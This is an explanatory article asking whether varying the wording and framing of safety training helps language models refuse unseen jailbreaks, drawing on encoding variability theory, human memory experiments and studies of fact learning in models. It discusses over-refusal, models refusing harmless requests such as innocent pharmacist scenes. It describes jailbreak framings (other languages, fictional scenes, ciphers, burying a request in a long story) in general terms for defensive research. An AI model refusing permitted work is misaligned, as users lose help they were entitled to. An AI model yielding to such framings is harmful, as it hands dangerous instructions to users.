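# Does varied safety training make refusals hold against new jailbreaks? A test of the encoding variability analogy

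## What does encoding variability theory predict, and what would that mean for refusals?

Encoding variability theory holds that people remember something better in a new setting if they learned it in several settings, because each setting leaves another cue that can later bring the memory back. Psychologists developed the idea from the 1950s onwards and have used it mainly to explain why spreading study over time works better than doing the same amount in one sitting.

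Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem. They train their models to decline harmful requests, and users then find phrasings that get around the training. Developers often respond by varying the training. They put the same harmful request into many wordings, languages and settings and train the model to decline all of them, hoping that it will also decline phrasings that were not in its training. If wording affects a model the way context affects a person's memory, encoding variability theory should predict when this will work.

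### Cues and context in human memory

Encoding is the stage at which an experience leaves a record in memory. Retrieval is the later stage at which the person gets that record back. A cue is anything present at retrieval that can bring back what the person learned, such as an exam question or the first line of a song. Salan, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in encoding context benefits item recognition*, define context by how slowly it changes. When a student sits in a library learning the names of muscles, the room, the furniture, the temperature and the student's mood stay much the same for an hour, so they are the context. The muscle names and positions being studied change from moment to moment, and these are the items.

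Context affects memory even when it has nothing to do with the task. Salan and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment in which Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson had people study pairs of words, such as "glue" and "chair", then asked them to recognise the individual words. People did substantially worse when "chair" appeared beside "table" than when it appeared beside "glue" again. Tulving and Thomson concluded from such results that a cue works to the extent that it matches what the person stored at learning, a principle known as encoding specificity.

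Studying under the conditions of the test only works for someone who knows those conditions. Salan and colleagues point out that students do not usually know how an exam will word its questions, and that people learning a profession will need the same knowledge in situations nobody can list in advance. Varied study is the proposed solution, because storing more cues, and a wider range of them, makes it more likely that some will match the test.

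So the theory depends on encoding specificity, because variety helps by making a match between study and test more likely. Variety should therefore help most when the test is unpredictable, and little or not at all when the test repeats the conditions of study. *Spacing Repetitions Over Long Timescales*, a review of research on the timing of study, gives an example. People who repeat material in quick succession often do better on an immediate test than people who space their repetitions out. Theories of this family attribute this to the context still being nearly the same moments after study.

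### From stimulus sampling to the spacing effect

The mathematics behind the theory comes from stimulus sampling theory, which the psychologist William Estes introduced in 1950. Most learning theorists of the time saw learning as the growth of a direct link between a stimulus and a response. The Association for Psychological Science's *Remembering William K. Estes* uses the example of a pigeon that learns to peck at a yellow light for food to explain how his view differed. Estes treated the light as a collection of many possible elements of yellowness. The pigeon notices a random subset of them on each trial, and only those elements become linked to the peck. After many trials most of the elements are linked, so almost any glimpse of the light sets off the response. The theory also explains why a well-trained bird occasionally fails to peck, since some random subsets still include unlinked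 elements.

What the learner takes in therefore differs from what the experimenter presents. Howard (2014), in *Mathematical learning theory through time*, counts this among the theory's key insights, along with the claim that what the learner takes in changes each time the same stimulus is presented. Estes and his colleague Clete Burke gave an early formal treatment of that variability in 1953, in which each element has its own fixed chance of being sampled.

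Atkinson and Estes (1962), in *Stimulus Sampling Theory*, worked out what follows when a learner trains in one situation and takes a test in another. They represent the similarity of two situations by the elements they share. Suppose that training in situation A has brought the probability of the correct response there to p, that a fraction w of the elements in situation B also belong to A, and that the response had probability g in B before any training. The probability of the response in B after training in A is then

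w × p + (1 − w) × g.

If training in A was perfect (p = 1), half of B's elements are shared (w = 0.5) and the response was rare in B beforehand (g = 0.1), the formula gives 0.55. If the two situations share no elements, w is zero, so nothing transfers and the response in B stays at g however long the training in A went on.

In two 1955 papers, Estes added time to the theory. He proposed that elements drift in and out of availability, so two presentations draw on nearly the same elements when they are close together and on different ones when they are far apart. Howard shows that this assumption explains several findings. Forgetting happens because linked elements become unavailable and unlinked ones replace them. An extinguished response can return after a rest because some elements were unavailable during extinction and still carry the old link. Drift also accounts for the spacing effect,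 in which repetitions spread out in time produce better memory after a delay than repetitions in quick succession. A second study session straight after the first draws mostly on elements the learner has already linked, while one after a longer gap draws on fresh elements.

Arthur Melton set out the corresponding account for human memory in 1970. The longer the gap between two encounters with an item, the more the surrounding context changes, and the wider the range of cues stored with the item. The explanation still appears in Little and Bjork's *A Special Issue Introduction* (2026), an overview of how cognitive psychology applies to education. They write that spacing makes encoding variability more likely and so can create several retrieval routes, though they also list another prominent idea, that the forgetting between sessions itself makes later study more effective. Researchers have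 long disputed how well encoding variability theory holds for people.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and how to count them

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece in an enormous body of text by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. This training doesn't treat dangerous requests differently from other text. After it, the model may well continue a question about poisons with a recipe for one, because recipes are a likely continuation. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and otherwise behave safely. In the simplest version, they collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal (a reply that declines to do what the user asked, with or without a reason), and adjust the weights until the model produces similar refusals by itself.

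Every prompt, meaning the text that a model receives, makes a request in some surface form, which includes its wording, language, format and framing. "How do I forge a doctor's prescription?" asks for forging instructions in plain English. A user could change the surface form and ask for the same instructions in Welsh, as a numbered table, or as a scene in a novel. A jailbreak is a prompt whose surface form gets a model to answer a harmful request that it would refuse if the user asked plainly.

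Researchers measure how often an attack works with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. If a researcher puts 100 harmful requests into the pharmacist scene and the model gives usable instructions for 30 of them, the attack success rate is 30%. This rate means little by itself, because a model that refuses everything would score 0%. Researchers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses to write any scene with a pharmacist in it is safer against this attack but less useful.

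Like the student who doesn't know what the exam will ask, a developer can't train a model on the exact jailbreak that someone will invent next year. But the developer can train on a wider range of surface forms, and encoding variability theory gives a reason to expect this to work. Unlike an exam writer, though, an attacker can tailor the prompt to the model's weaknesses.

### A simple model of why variety should help

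The illustrative model below makes the prediction more precise. It keeps Estes's random samples but simplifies nearly everything else, and its round numbers don't come from any experiment.

We can model context as a large pool of elements. Each exposure to an item stores a fraction s of the pool along with the item. At test, m elements of context are present, and the learner recalls the item if at least one of them was stored with it. Recall then depends on coverage, c, the share of the pool stored by the time of the test.

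If every exposure takes place in the same context, each one stores the same elements over again, and c stays at s no matter how many exposures there are. If every exposure takes place in a fresh context, each one draws a new random sample. A given element escapes one sample with probability 1 − s, and it escapes k samples in a row with probability (1 − s)^k. Coverage after k varied exposures is therefore

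c = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Atkinson and Estes give the same expression for the share of elements linked to the correct response after k trials, except that theirs also allows for trials on which the learner learns nothing.

Recall fails only if all m elements at test are missing from the store. That happens with probability (1 − c)^m, so

probability of recall = 1 − (1 − c)^m.

Suppose each exposure stores a fifth of the pool (s = 0.2), there are five exposures (k = 5), and three elements are present at test (m = 3). Coverage is 0.2 and recall is about 0.49 when the context stays constant, compared with about 0.67 and 0.96 when it varies. The number of exposures is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from varying the context.

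These figures assume that the test context is drawn at random from the pool. If the test takes place in the context used for all five constant exposures, every contextual element present at test has already been stored, and recall is certain. A learner who studied in five other places would still have a 0.96 probability of recall. Constant practice therefore has a slight advantage when the test context is known in advance, as encoding specificity predicts.

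A more serious limit appears when the test contains elements of a kind that no exposure could have sampled. Let a share q of the elements at test lie outside the pool altogether. An element at test then has only a (1 − q)c chance of being in store, and the probability of recall becomes

1 − (1 − (1 − q)c)^m.

| Share of test elements outside the pool (q) | Recall after constant study | Recall after varied study |
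|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.9, varied study still roughly triples the chance of recall, but recall fails four times out of five. Even if study had covered the entire pool, recall could not rise above 0.27, because most of what is present at test was never in the pool. At q = 1, the zero-overlap case of Atkinson and Estes, variety has no effect. For a developer, this means that training a model to refuse a hundred paraphrases in plain English may do very little to make it refuse a prompt in cipher.

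The model also assumes that a single stored element is enough for recall, which matters a good deal for jailbreaks. Atkinson and Estes use a different rule, in which the probability of the response equals the proportion of the elements present that are linked to it. Suppose a harmful request has three elements, and after varied training someone wraps it in a long story that adds 27 elements the training never touched. Under the single-element rule, refusal stays at 0.96 because the three original elements are still there. Under the proportion rule, refusal is 0.67 for the bare request and drops to about 0.07 inside the story, because none of the 27 new elements is linked to refusal. Atkinson and Estes apply the same arithmetic to conditioning experiments, where background sights and sounds with no link to the trained response make it less likely. If jailbreaks succeed even when the prompt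 contains the plain request unchanged, that would favour the proportion rule over the single-element rule.

Refusals could also do better than the table suggests. The model counts only elements of context, but a harmful request keeps its meaning in every surface form, and that meaning could itself act as a cue. *Memory Out of Context* (Antony, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues for something like this in people, based on a computer simulation of the brain regions that store episodes. It proposes that adding routes to a memory ("more connections") may matter less than strengthening what the learning occasions have in common ("stronger connections"), which makes the memory rely less on its original context. Five framings of the forgery request have the forgery in common. If varied training strengthened the language model's response to that shared part, refusals could survive in a framing with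 no familiar surface features. A refusal rate well above zero at q = 1 would therefore be evidence that training did something other than store surface cues.

### Matching the parts of the analogy

| Human memory | Safety training |
|---|---|
| The item to remember | The refusal |
| Context: place, mood, task, neighbouring words | Surface form: wording, language, format, framing |
| A study trial | A training example |
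| A changed context at test | An unseen jailbreak |
| Successful recall | Refusal of the harmful request |
| Failure to recall | A harmful answer, which raises the attack success rate |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. In a typical memory experiment, people learn a list of words, each with its own contexts. Safety training teaches one kind of response, the refusal, to thousands of different requests. In that respect, a model in training is more like Estes's pigeon, which learned a single response to many samples of stimulation, than like a student learning vocabulary. So the older, conditioning form of the theory is probably the better guide to refusals.

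Context also changes differently in people and in models. A person's context drifts on its own as time passes and moods change, and encoding variability theory explains the spacing effect through this drift. A finished model has no such drift. Its weights ordinarily stay fixed between conversations, and its context is whatever the prompt contains, including any earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the company that runs it. The developer, or a program the developer uses, supplies any variety in the training examples. Experiments in which researchers deliberately change a person's context therefore bear more directly on refusals than the large literature on spacing does.

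Memory researchers also disagree about what has to vary. Salan and colleagues report that one group, led by Jeffrey Karpicke, distinguishes encoding variability, where a person processes the item itself in different ways, from context variability, where the surroundings differ, and holds that only context variability improves memory for the item. Salan and colleagues doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two, because a change of surroundings may also change which features of the item a person takes in. Similarly, in safety training, a developer can reword the harmful request, or leave it alone and change the situation around it, for instance by placing it late in a long conversation about something else. Both are encoding variability in the broad sense, but they may have different effects.

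The analogy is weakest on over-refusal, because recall is always the goal in the sampling model, while refusal is right only for some requests. If training links refusals to the surface forms of harmful requests, a harmless request in one of those forms will contain the same cues. By the arithmetic above, a user who asks for an innocent scene about a pharmacist would get a refusal 96% of the time. Taken literally, the theory predicts that varied safety training will make models both safer and less useful, with the greatest loss of usefulness in the surface forms that the training covered. To avoid this, refusal must depend on what the prompt asks for, and a theory of context cues does not explain how to achieve that.

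### Three ways to test a refusal

A jailbreak can be new in several ways, and encoding variability theory does not predict the same result for all of them. Suppose a model has learned to refuse a request for a forged prescription when it is written in plain English, written in French, or framed as a scene in a novel.

A rewording test keeps the request and the kind of framing but changes the words. For example, the researcher might write another scene from a novel, with different characters, in which someone explains how to forge a prescription. Most of the test prompt resembles something in training, so q is close to zero and the theory predicts a large advantage for varied training. It would be surprising if varied training failed this test, and passing it would provide little evidence of protection against jailbreaks of a different kind.

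A new-request test pairs a familiar framing with an unfamiliar harmful request. For example, the model is asked to write a scene for a novel about counterfeit banknotes, having never learned to refuse anything about banknotes. The memory form of the theory makes no useful prediction here, because studying the word "chair" in five rooms does not help anyone recall the word "lamp". The conditioning form predicts that the model will refuse, because the framing is already linked to refusal. By the same reasoning, the model should also refuse harmless scenes. If it refuses the counterfeiting scene but writes a harmless one, it has learned something about harm that a link between framing and refusal cannot explain.

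The new-framing test matters most for the developer's hope. The request may be an old one, but its surface form is of a kind absent from training, such as a cipher or a code fragment that the model has to complete. Here q may be large. The theory predicts an advantage for varied training only to the extent that the new framing shares elements with the old ones.

Nobody can read q off a prompt, because how similar two framings look to a person may not match how much they have in common inside the model. Atkinson and Estes had the same problem with animals. They proposed estimating overlap by training a response in one situation and measuring how much of it transfers to another. This is legitimate if the estimate then predicts the result of a further experiment. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because any amount of transfer could be explained afterwards by assuming a matching amount of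 overlap. A claim that encoding variability explains a model's refusals therefore needs an estimate of similarity from another source, or at least a prediction made before the test.

### What a fair experiment holds fixed

The theory makes a claim about variety alone, so a test of it has to compare training sets that differ only in variety. When variety changes, the number of training examples, the range of harmful topics, and the answers the model learns to give tend to change too.

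Suppose two identical copies of a model are trained to refuse the same 1,000 harmful requests. The first copy trains on each request five times in the same plain wording, while the second trains on each request once in each of five surface forms. Both train on 5,000 examples, with the same refusal to each request. If the second copy then refuses more requests in held-out surface forms, which are kept out of training to test generalisation, variety is the likely reason.

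Other differences between the training sets can easily confound this comparison. A developer who adds 4,000 varied examples to 1,000 plain ones has also given the model five times as much safety training. New examples often bring new topics, and a model that has learned to refuse requests about forgery, poisons and stalking may do better than one that has learned only about forgery, regardless of wording. If the varied examples also include careful refusals that explain the danger, while the plain ones include a single curt sentence, any improvement may come from the explanations.

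One way to control for the quantity of training is to train the constant condition for longer. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) does this for factual knowledge. It compares training that repeats the statement of a fact with training on varied examples of the same fact, then extends the repeated training to 192 steps to see whether repetition alone can catch up. Some of the varied examples spelled out implications of the facts, which might have given away the conclusions that the test asked for, so the study also trained a model on 24 varied prompts that asked only for recall and paraphrase. A study of refusals could do the equivalent by removing from the varied set anything that resembles the test framing, so that a model trained on one cipher is not tested on another cipher as if it were a new kind of attack.

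The timing of repetitions must also be controlled. Salan and colleagues point out that in some earlier studies the varied conditions also had longer gaps between repetitions, so the spacing effect could have produced the benefit. The same problem arises in training a language model if five identical copies appear one after another while the five varied versions are scattered through the training set, because the two sets then differ in spacing as well as variety. Shuffling both sets in the same way removes the problem.

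A comparison can also fail because the test is too easy. Salan and colleagues discuss an experiment by Zhang and Hupbach in which variety made no difference to recognition, but people in both conditions had recognised more than 90% of the items, which left almost no room for a difference to appear. Similarly, if the model with constant training already refuses 98 of 100 reworded requests, variety can add at most two more refusals. The researcher needs harder prompts, ideally at several distances from the training set, because the theory predicts a large benefit for prompts made of familiar elements and a benefit that shrinks towards nothing as the share of unfamiliar elements grows.

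The test should also include harmless requests in the same surface forms as the harmful ones. Varied training might, for example, cut the success rate from 40% to 10% for attacks that ask for a scene in a novel. If the model still writes harmless scenes as often as before, it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If its refusals of harmless scenes have risen by a similar amount, it has mostly learned to refuse any request for a scene in a novel.

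## Does studying in varied contexts improve human memory?

Studying in varied contexts improves memory under some conditions, but under others it makes no difference or harms it. Psychologists have tested the idea since the 1970s by having people study the same material the same number of times while changing the surroundings or the task they do with it. The results depend heavily on whether people try to recall the material at each repetition or simply see it again, and on the kind of final test.

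### Changing rooms between study sessions

The best-known evidence for varying study contexts is a 1978 experiment by Steven Smith, Arthur Glenberg and Robert Bjork. People studied a list of words in two sessions three hours apart, either in the same room both times or in two very different rooms. They then took a recall test in a place new to all of them. Those who had switched rooms recalled more words. The experiment had only 16 participants, but other researchers have cited the paper more than 800 times, partly because students often hear the opposite advice, to keep studying in one good place.

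In *Where and how to learn*, Imundo, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the benefit holds with gaps of days rather than hours, and whether it applies to retrieval practice, which means learning by trying to recall the answer. Students first studied 36 nouns in one place. Two days later, in the same place or a new one, some restudied the list while others tried to recall it without feedback. After another two days, everyone took a recall test in a third place.

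In the first experiment, with 106 students, those who restudied the words in a new place recalled 35% of them at the end, compared with 28% for those who restudied in the original place, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among students who practised recall instead, changing places clearly hurt final recall, which was 18% for those who practised in a new place and 37% for those who practised in the original place. The new surroundings had made practice much harder (17% recalled, compared with 36%), and nearly every word students recalled at the end was one they had already recalled in practice. Without feedback, they could not relearn the words they missed.

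The second experiment, with 203 students, let the recall groups see the list again before they practised. The harm disappeared, and both recall groups finished with 27%. This time restudying in a new place clearly helped, with students scoring 26% against 14% in the old place. However, students in the new place also worked alone with flashcards, while those in the old place sat in groups at computers. The result therefore supports varied study broadly, but it doesn't show that a change of room alone would have been enough.

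### Faces and names over changing scenes

Smith and Handy (2014), in *Effects of Varied and Constant Environmental Contexts on Acquisition and Retention*, used video clips as contexts because they wanted stronger memory cues than rooms provide. They cite a review of earlier research in which returning people to their original surroundings improved memory by an average of only 0.28 standard deviations. Students saw 20 unfamiliar faces, each with a first name, superimposed on five-second clips of everyday scenes such as a walk through a bookshop.

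In the first three experiments, students then went through five rounds of retrieval practice. A face appeared over a clip, the student wrote down the name, and the correct name appeared with the face. In the constant condition, each face always appeared over the clip from the original study phase, while in the varied condition it appeared over a new clip in every round. The fourth experiment kept both conditions but replaced retrieval practice with restudy, so students saw each face and name together five more times.

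| Experiment | Practice | Final test | End of practice, constant / varied | Final recall, constant / varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (45 students) | Retrieval | Two days later, new scenes | 93% / 63% | 43% / 61% |
| 2 (48 students) | Retrieval | Two days later, no scenes | 97% / 83% | 49% / 76% |
| 3 (21 students) | Retrieval | Minutes later, no scenes | 93% / 72% | 54% / 73% |
| 4 (36 students) | Restudy | Two days later, no scenes | 83% / 71% | 51% / 36% |

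(The end-of-practice figures for the fourth experiment come from a short test on four of the names, over new scenes.)

Changing the scenes slowed learning in all three retrieval experiments, but students in the varied condition recalled more names on the final test. In the third experiment, recall in the constant condition fell from 93% to 54% in about five minutes, while recall in the varied condition barely fell. The drop in the constant condition was too fast for ordinary forgetting. Those students had been relying on the scenes, and they lost many of the names when the scenes disappeared.

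There was no benefit with restudy. Scores tended to be higher in the constant condition, although neither difference in the fourth experiment was statistically significant. Smith and Handy had 36 participants, and they calculate that 38 would have given them an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the average in the first three experiments. They could have missed a much smaller benefit, but a larger sample would be unlikely to turn a 15-point deficit into a large advantage.

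### Why Smith and Handy rejected encoding variability

Encoding variability theory predicts that varying the background scene will improve memory for names in all four experiments, whether students practice by trying to recall each name or by reading it. Smith and Handy found this benefit in only three, and concluded that a rival account fit their results better.

That rival is the new theory of disuse, which Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992. In this theory, every memory has two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall the memory with the cues available at the moment. Storage strength is how well established the memory is in the long run. Recalling something increases its storage strength, and the increase is larger when recall is difficult. An unfamiliar scene makes recall harder by removing a helpful cue, so each success (or, with feedback, perhaps each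 serious attempt) adds more storage strength. Students who always see the original scene get more names right in practice but gain less storage strength from each one.

The fourth experiment is stronger evidence against the simple version of encoding variability than for this alternative. Smith and Handy acknowledge that the new theory of disuse makes no clear prediction when nobody practises retrieval. Imundo and colleagues later used the same theory to explain why restudy in a new place did help. They argued that a change of place lowers retrieval strength and so makes restudy more effective. Because the theory can explain both a benefit from varied restudy and the lack of one, neither result gives it much support.

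The benefit in the first three experiments is also hard to explain by encoding variability. None of the practice scenes appeared in the final test, so under the sampling model, storing more of them could not have improved the match between study and test unless students pictured the scenes. Otherwise, something must have strengthened the link between the face and the name.

Smith and Handy describe one way this could happen, using MINERVA 2, a computer model of memory that Douglas Hintzman published in 1986. Each experience leaves a separate trace in the model. A cue such as a face activates all the traces that contain it, and the model adds their contents into what Hintzman called an echo. Suppose a student has seen one face six times with the name Norman. If the same bookshop was behind it each time, the bookshop is in all six traces and is as strong in the echo as the name. If the scene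 changed each time, "Norman" is in six traces and each scene is in only one, so the name stands out. The student then has a decontextualised memory, which no longer depends on context cues.

This resembles the "stronger connections" that Antony and colleagues proposed. But MINERVA 2 alone doesn't explain the fourth experiment, because six restudied pairs would also leave six traces, and their scenes should fade in the same way.

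Changing scenes may instead have taught students to ignore the background and look at the face. The second and third experiments removed the scenes from the final test, so a better ability to ignore distractions during the test can't fully explain the varied group's advantage. But Smith and Handy could not rule out that those students paid more attention to the faces during practice.

### Later experiments with retrieval practice

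A larger follow-up was less encouraging. In *The crutch of context-dependency*, Smith and Handy (2015) had 337 students learn the English translations of 20 Tagalog words shown over photographs. Students completed one to five rounds of retrieval practice with feedback, over either the same photograph or new ones, and then took a test with no photographs. Changing the photographs again made practice harder and reduced forgetting, measured as the drop from the last practice round to the final test. But final recall did not differ significantly between the varied and constant conditions.

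Final recall is the better measure here. The original photographs raised scores during practice, so scores in the constant condition could drop more when the photographs were removed, even if those students ended up knowing just as many words. Imundo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that varied practice helps after enough rounds, but the analysis of final recall found no significant interaction between variety and the number of rounds. The weaker result may be partly due to the instructions, since the researchers told students in advance that the test would have no pictures and that they should concentrate on the words.

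*The role of variable retrieval in effective learning* (Butowska-Buczyńska, Kliś and colleagues, 2024) raises a different concern about experiments of this kind. A random background that is new in every round can't help anyone recall the answer, so these experiments show more about the harm of relying on a constant cue than about the benefit of having several useful ones. The paper's own experiments varied cues that people were supposed to use. Polish speakers learned Finnish words inside Polish sentences, such as "Dad is sweeping the *lattia*", where *lattia* means "floor". In the constant condition, the same sentence appeared in all five rounds. In the varied condition, the sentence changed between rounds, with a dog lying on the *lattia* in one and a cat sliding across it in another. The final test gave only the Finnish word.

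Varied sentences led to better final recall in all six experiments with Finnish words. Two of these experiments compared retrieval practice with restudy, giving the correct translations in both. Averaged over the two kinds of practice, people tested immediately recalled 61% of the words after varied sentences and 53% after constant ones. When the test came a day later, they recalled 58% and 51%. In both cases, variety helped more with retrieval practice than with restudy. A seventh experiment used short geology lectures instead of vocabulary. People who had answered several different questions about a concept did better on a new question about it than people who had answered one question repeatedly.

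These experiments are stronger evidence of the benefit than the earlier ones, but their varied condition changed more than the context. Five sentences about a floor give more information about what *lattia* means than one sentence. Without feedback in the first experiment, people could work out some translations from the sentences alone. Feedback in the later experiments gave everyone the same access to the answers, but varied sentences could still have led people to think about the word's meaning in more ways.

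Butowska-Buczyńska and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the varied questions were only rephrased versions of one another, and variety made no difference. They suggest that rephrasing may not have changed the questions enough. They also found that people misjudge the benefit of variety. Even after the final test in one experiment, participants estimated that they had recalled 68% of the constant items and 57% of the varied ones, though they had recalled more of the varied ones. Constant practice had gone more smoothly, and people took that as a sign that they were learning more.

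### How the final test changes the result

Many older experiments found no benefit from variety, or found that constant study was better. Postman and Knecht (1983) presented words in either the same sentence or different sentences, and later researchers often cite their study as evidence against the theory. In 1982, Young and Bellezza had people judge each word twice, rating either its pleasantness or the size of the thing it named. People remembered more words when they made the same judgement both times.

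Zawadzka, Baloro and colleagues (2021), in *On the memory benefits of repeated study with variable tasks*, ran ten experiments to find out why the benefit is so hard to reproduce. Participants saw each word two or three times and answered a yes/no question about it, such as "Could you paint it green?" The question either stayed the same or changed each time. The researchers then varied the final test:

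- In free recall, where people wrote down as many words as they could without any cues, changing the questions made no difference in any of the five experiments that used this test.
- When each word's category served as a cue (for instance, "type of ship"), changing the questions helped people who had seen the words three times, but not those who had seen them twice.
- When the cue was a related word, such as "giraffe" for "neck", changing the questions also helped after three presentations.
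- When the cue was a rhyme, such as "enable" for "table", it did not help.

One of the experiments had all participants complete identical study sessions, then tested half with free recall and half with category cues. Varied study improved recall only in the group given cues. Another experiment showed each word for exactly two seconds, so that people could not spend longer on the new questions. Recall was still higher with varied study, at 68% compared with 61% without variation.

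Zawadzka and colleagues explain the pattern with Glenberg's 1979 theory that a memory contains several kinds of information, including the item's meaning, the surroundings where the person met it, and its links to other items on the list. Questions about colour and function add to what people store about a word's meaning. A category name draws on that meaning, while a rhyme draws on sound, and free recall relies mostly on the surroundings and the links. Encoding specificity therefore applies to variety as well, and variety helps if the kind of information that varied during study is the kind the test uses.

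The participants in these experiments never practised retrieval. Together with the second experiment by Imundo and colleagues, these results show that the benefit does not require retrieval practice, although the face-name experiments alone might suggest that it does.

Salan and colleagues extended the evidence to recognition, in which people see an item and decide whether they have studied it. In all four of their experiments, people recognised items better after more varied study. In the first, longer gaps between repetitions may have produced part of the benefit. The second controlled the gaps, and people still recognised 86% of words studied with two different questions, compared with 82% of words studied twice with the same question. Whether the two questions were about similar or very different properties made no difference.

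The last of the four experiments is the most useful, because it also varied how closely the test matched study. 78 people saw each word three times, answering one, two or three different questions about it in total. A day later, they answered a question about each word before deciding whether they had studied it. This question was either one they had already answered about that word or completely new.

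| Questions asked during study | Words recognised after a familiar question | Words recognised after a new question |
|---|---|---|
| The same one three times | 84% | 75% |
| Two different ones | 88% | 82% |
| Three different ones | 90% | 86% |

Variety helped more when the question at test was new (a gap of 11 percentage points between the top and bottom rows) than when it was familiar (6 points), as encoding variability predicts. But encoding variability also predicts that constant study should do at least as well as varied study when the question is familiar, and it did worse. Salan and colleagues suggest that attention may be responsible. Someone who answers the same question about "fish" for the third time can repeat the earlier answer without thinking about fish. If attention is responsible, part of the benefit comes from avoiding monotony and might have little to do with cues.

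Recognition tests also produce false alarms, where people claim to have studied a word they never saw. These are the closest human equivalent of over-refusal, and people made them for 18% of the new words in this experiment. Because each participant studied words in all three ways, a false alarm can't be attributed to any one way of studying, so the experiment doesn't show whether varied study makes false alarms more likely.

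### Does variety explain why repetition works?

A further objection is that the encoding variability account limits how much repetition can improve recall. Suppose people recall 30% of words after seeing them once. If a second viewing leaves an equally good, independent record, recall fails only when both records fail, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. People should therefore recall 51% of the words. On this account, varied contexts can at best make the two records independent, so recall should never exceed 51%. The sampling model has the same ceiling, since each varied exposure is an independent draw.

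Benjamin and Tullis (2010), in *What makes distributed practice effective?*, argue that people often recall repeated items better than two independent records would allow, a result known as superadditivity. They also note that lengthening the gap between repetitions improves memory up to a point and then makes it worse. If longer gaps worked only by making the records more independent, there would be no obvious reason for the benefit to reverse.

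They propose that repetition works through reminding. Meeting an item again can bring the first encounter to mind, and this retrieval strengthens the memory. The second record then builds on the first, so recall can be better than two independent records would allow. When the second encounter comes later or differs more from the first, reminding helps more but is less likely to happen, which explains why very long gaps do harm.

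Reminding could also explain why many results on varied study conflict. Zawadzka and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to think back to an earlier encounter when the context is the same. Changing the context would then add cues but reduce reminding, and the two effects could cancel out. Retrieval practice avoids this problem because it makes people think back, and feedback supplies the answer if they fail. Smith and Handy accept that reminding is consistent with the results of all four of their face-name experiments. But few studies measure reminding directly, and without that measurement researchers can easily use it after the fact to explain almost any result.

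Another well-known argument against encoding variability has weakened. In 1978, Brian Ross and Thomas Landauer reasoned that if spacing works by varying the context, people should be more likely to recall at least one of two unrelated words when the words appeared far apart on a list. The contexts of the two words would then differ more. Ross and Landauer did not find this effect, but according to Salan and colleagues, Lynn Lohnas and two co-authors found it in several sets of data in 2011. Their finding supports the theory's prediction but does not answer the separate objection about superadditivity.

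Lohnas (2025), in *Temporal associations supporting repetitions in free recall*, describes an emerging consensus that two complementary mechanisms contribute to the effects of repetition and spacing on memory. The mechanisms usually proposed are varied context and reminding.

### What the human evidence predicts

Varied practice should help most when learners produce the answer themselves and then see the correct one, and when the test is unfamiliar but draws on the kind of information that varied during practice. Restudying material in varied ways can also help, but less reliably. Simply rephrasing the material may do little, and practicing recall in a new context without feedback can do harm if learners mostly fail.

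The benefit is also probably smaller than the face-name experiments suggest. Those experiments found advantages of 18 to 27 percentage points with groups of 9 to 25 students. In the larger experiments that found a benefit, it was mostly between 4 and 12 points.

A comparison of varied and constant safety training for language models should therefore also record whether the model wrote its own refusals or copied supplied ones. Refusal rates during training could mislead developers, just as smooth practice misled the people learning Finnish, because a model trained on a single surface form may look better until that form changes.

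## Do language models use facts better when they learn them in varied wordings?

Language models answer new questions about a fact more reliably when they learned it in several wordings, and repeating one wording for longer does not usually make up the difference. Learning a fact is also the closest parallel in language models to the human memory experiments, because there is a single target to recall, such as where a person works. Researchers can state the fact in one wording or several, then ask a question that did not appear in training.

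### Facts that models memorised but could not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. In the basic version, each person had one six-sentence biography, and every biography gave these details in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies and then taught them to answer questions about half of the people. They tested the models with the same questions about the other half, whose details had appeared in training only in the biographies.

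The models could complete the biographies almost perfectly, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times also failed. Varying the biographies made a very large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, details in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, details in five random orders | 70% |
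| Five wordings, details in random order | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the details helped more than changing the words.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain these results by where the model stores each fact. They trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's internal state at successive points in a biography. When the model had trained on single biographies, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had linked the employer to the details that always came before it (this birth date, that university) instead of to the person. A question gives only the person's name, so it lacks the cues the model needs. After training on five varied biographies, a classifier could identify nearly every detail as soon as the person's name had appeared.

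This is an example of encoding specificity, since the name is the only cue that the biography and the question share. But variety seems to have helped by strengthening that cue rather than by adding others. When the order changes from one biography to the next, only the name reliably predicts the employer. The result therefore fits the "stronger connections" account of Antony and colleagues better than the idea that each wording adds a separate route to the memory.

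Allen-Zhu and Li also report a result that is harder to explain with either account. When they added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people who still had only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Encoding variability theory gives no reason to expect this, because the extra cues are for facts about other people. The models had apparently learned a way of storing biographies that also worked for people without varied ones. The benefit depended on adding similar material, as general text from Wikipedia and books did not produce it.

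### Variety or extra training?

Paraphrases also helped models that had already finished their main training. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, trained three such models on news more recent than their original training data. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steadily as the number of paraphrases increased to ten. Mistral 7B scored 50% after training on the original articles and 59% after training on the paraphrases as well. In *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025), accuracy began to level off at around three paraphrases per fact. The sampling model also predicts diminishing returns, because each new sample overlaps more with what the learner has already stored.

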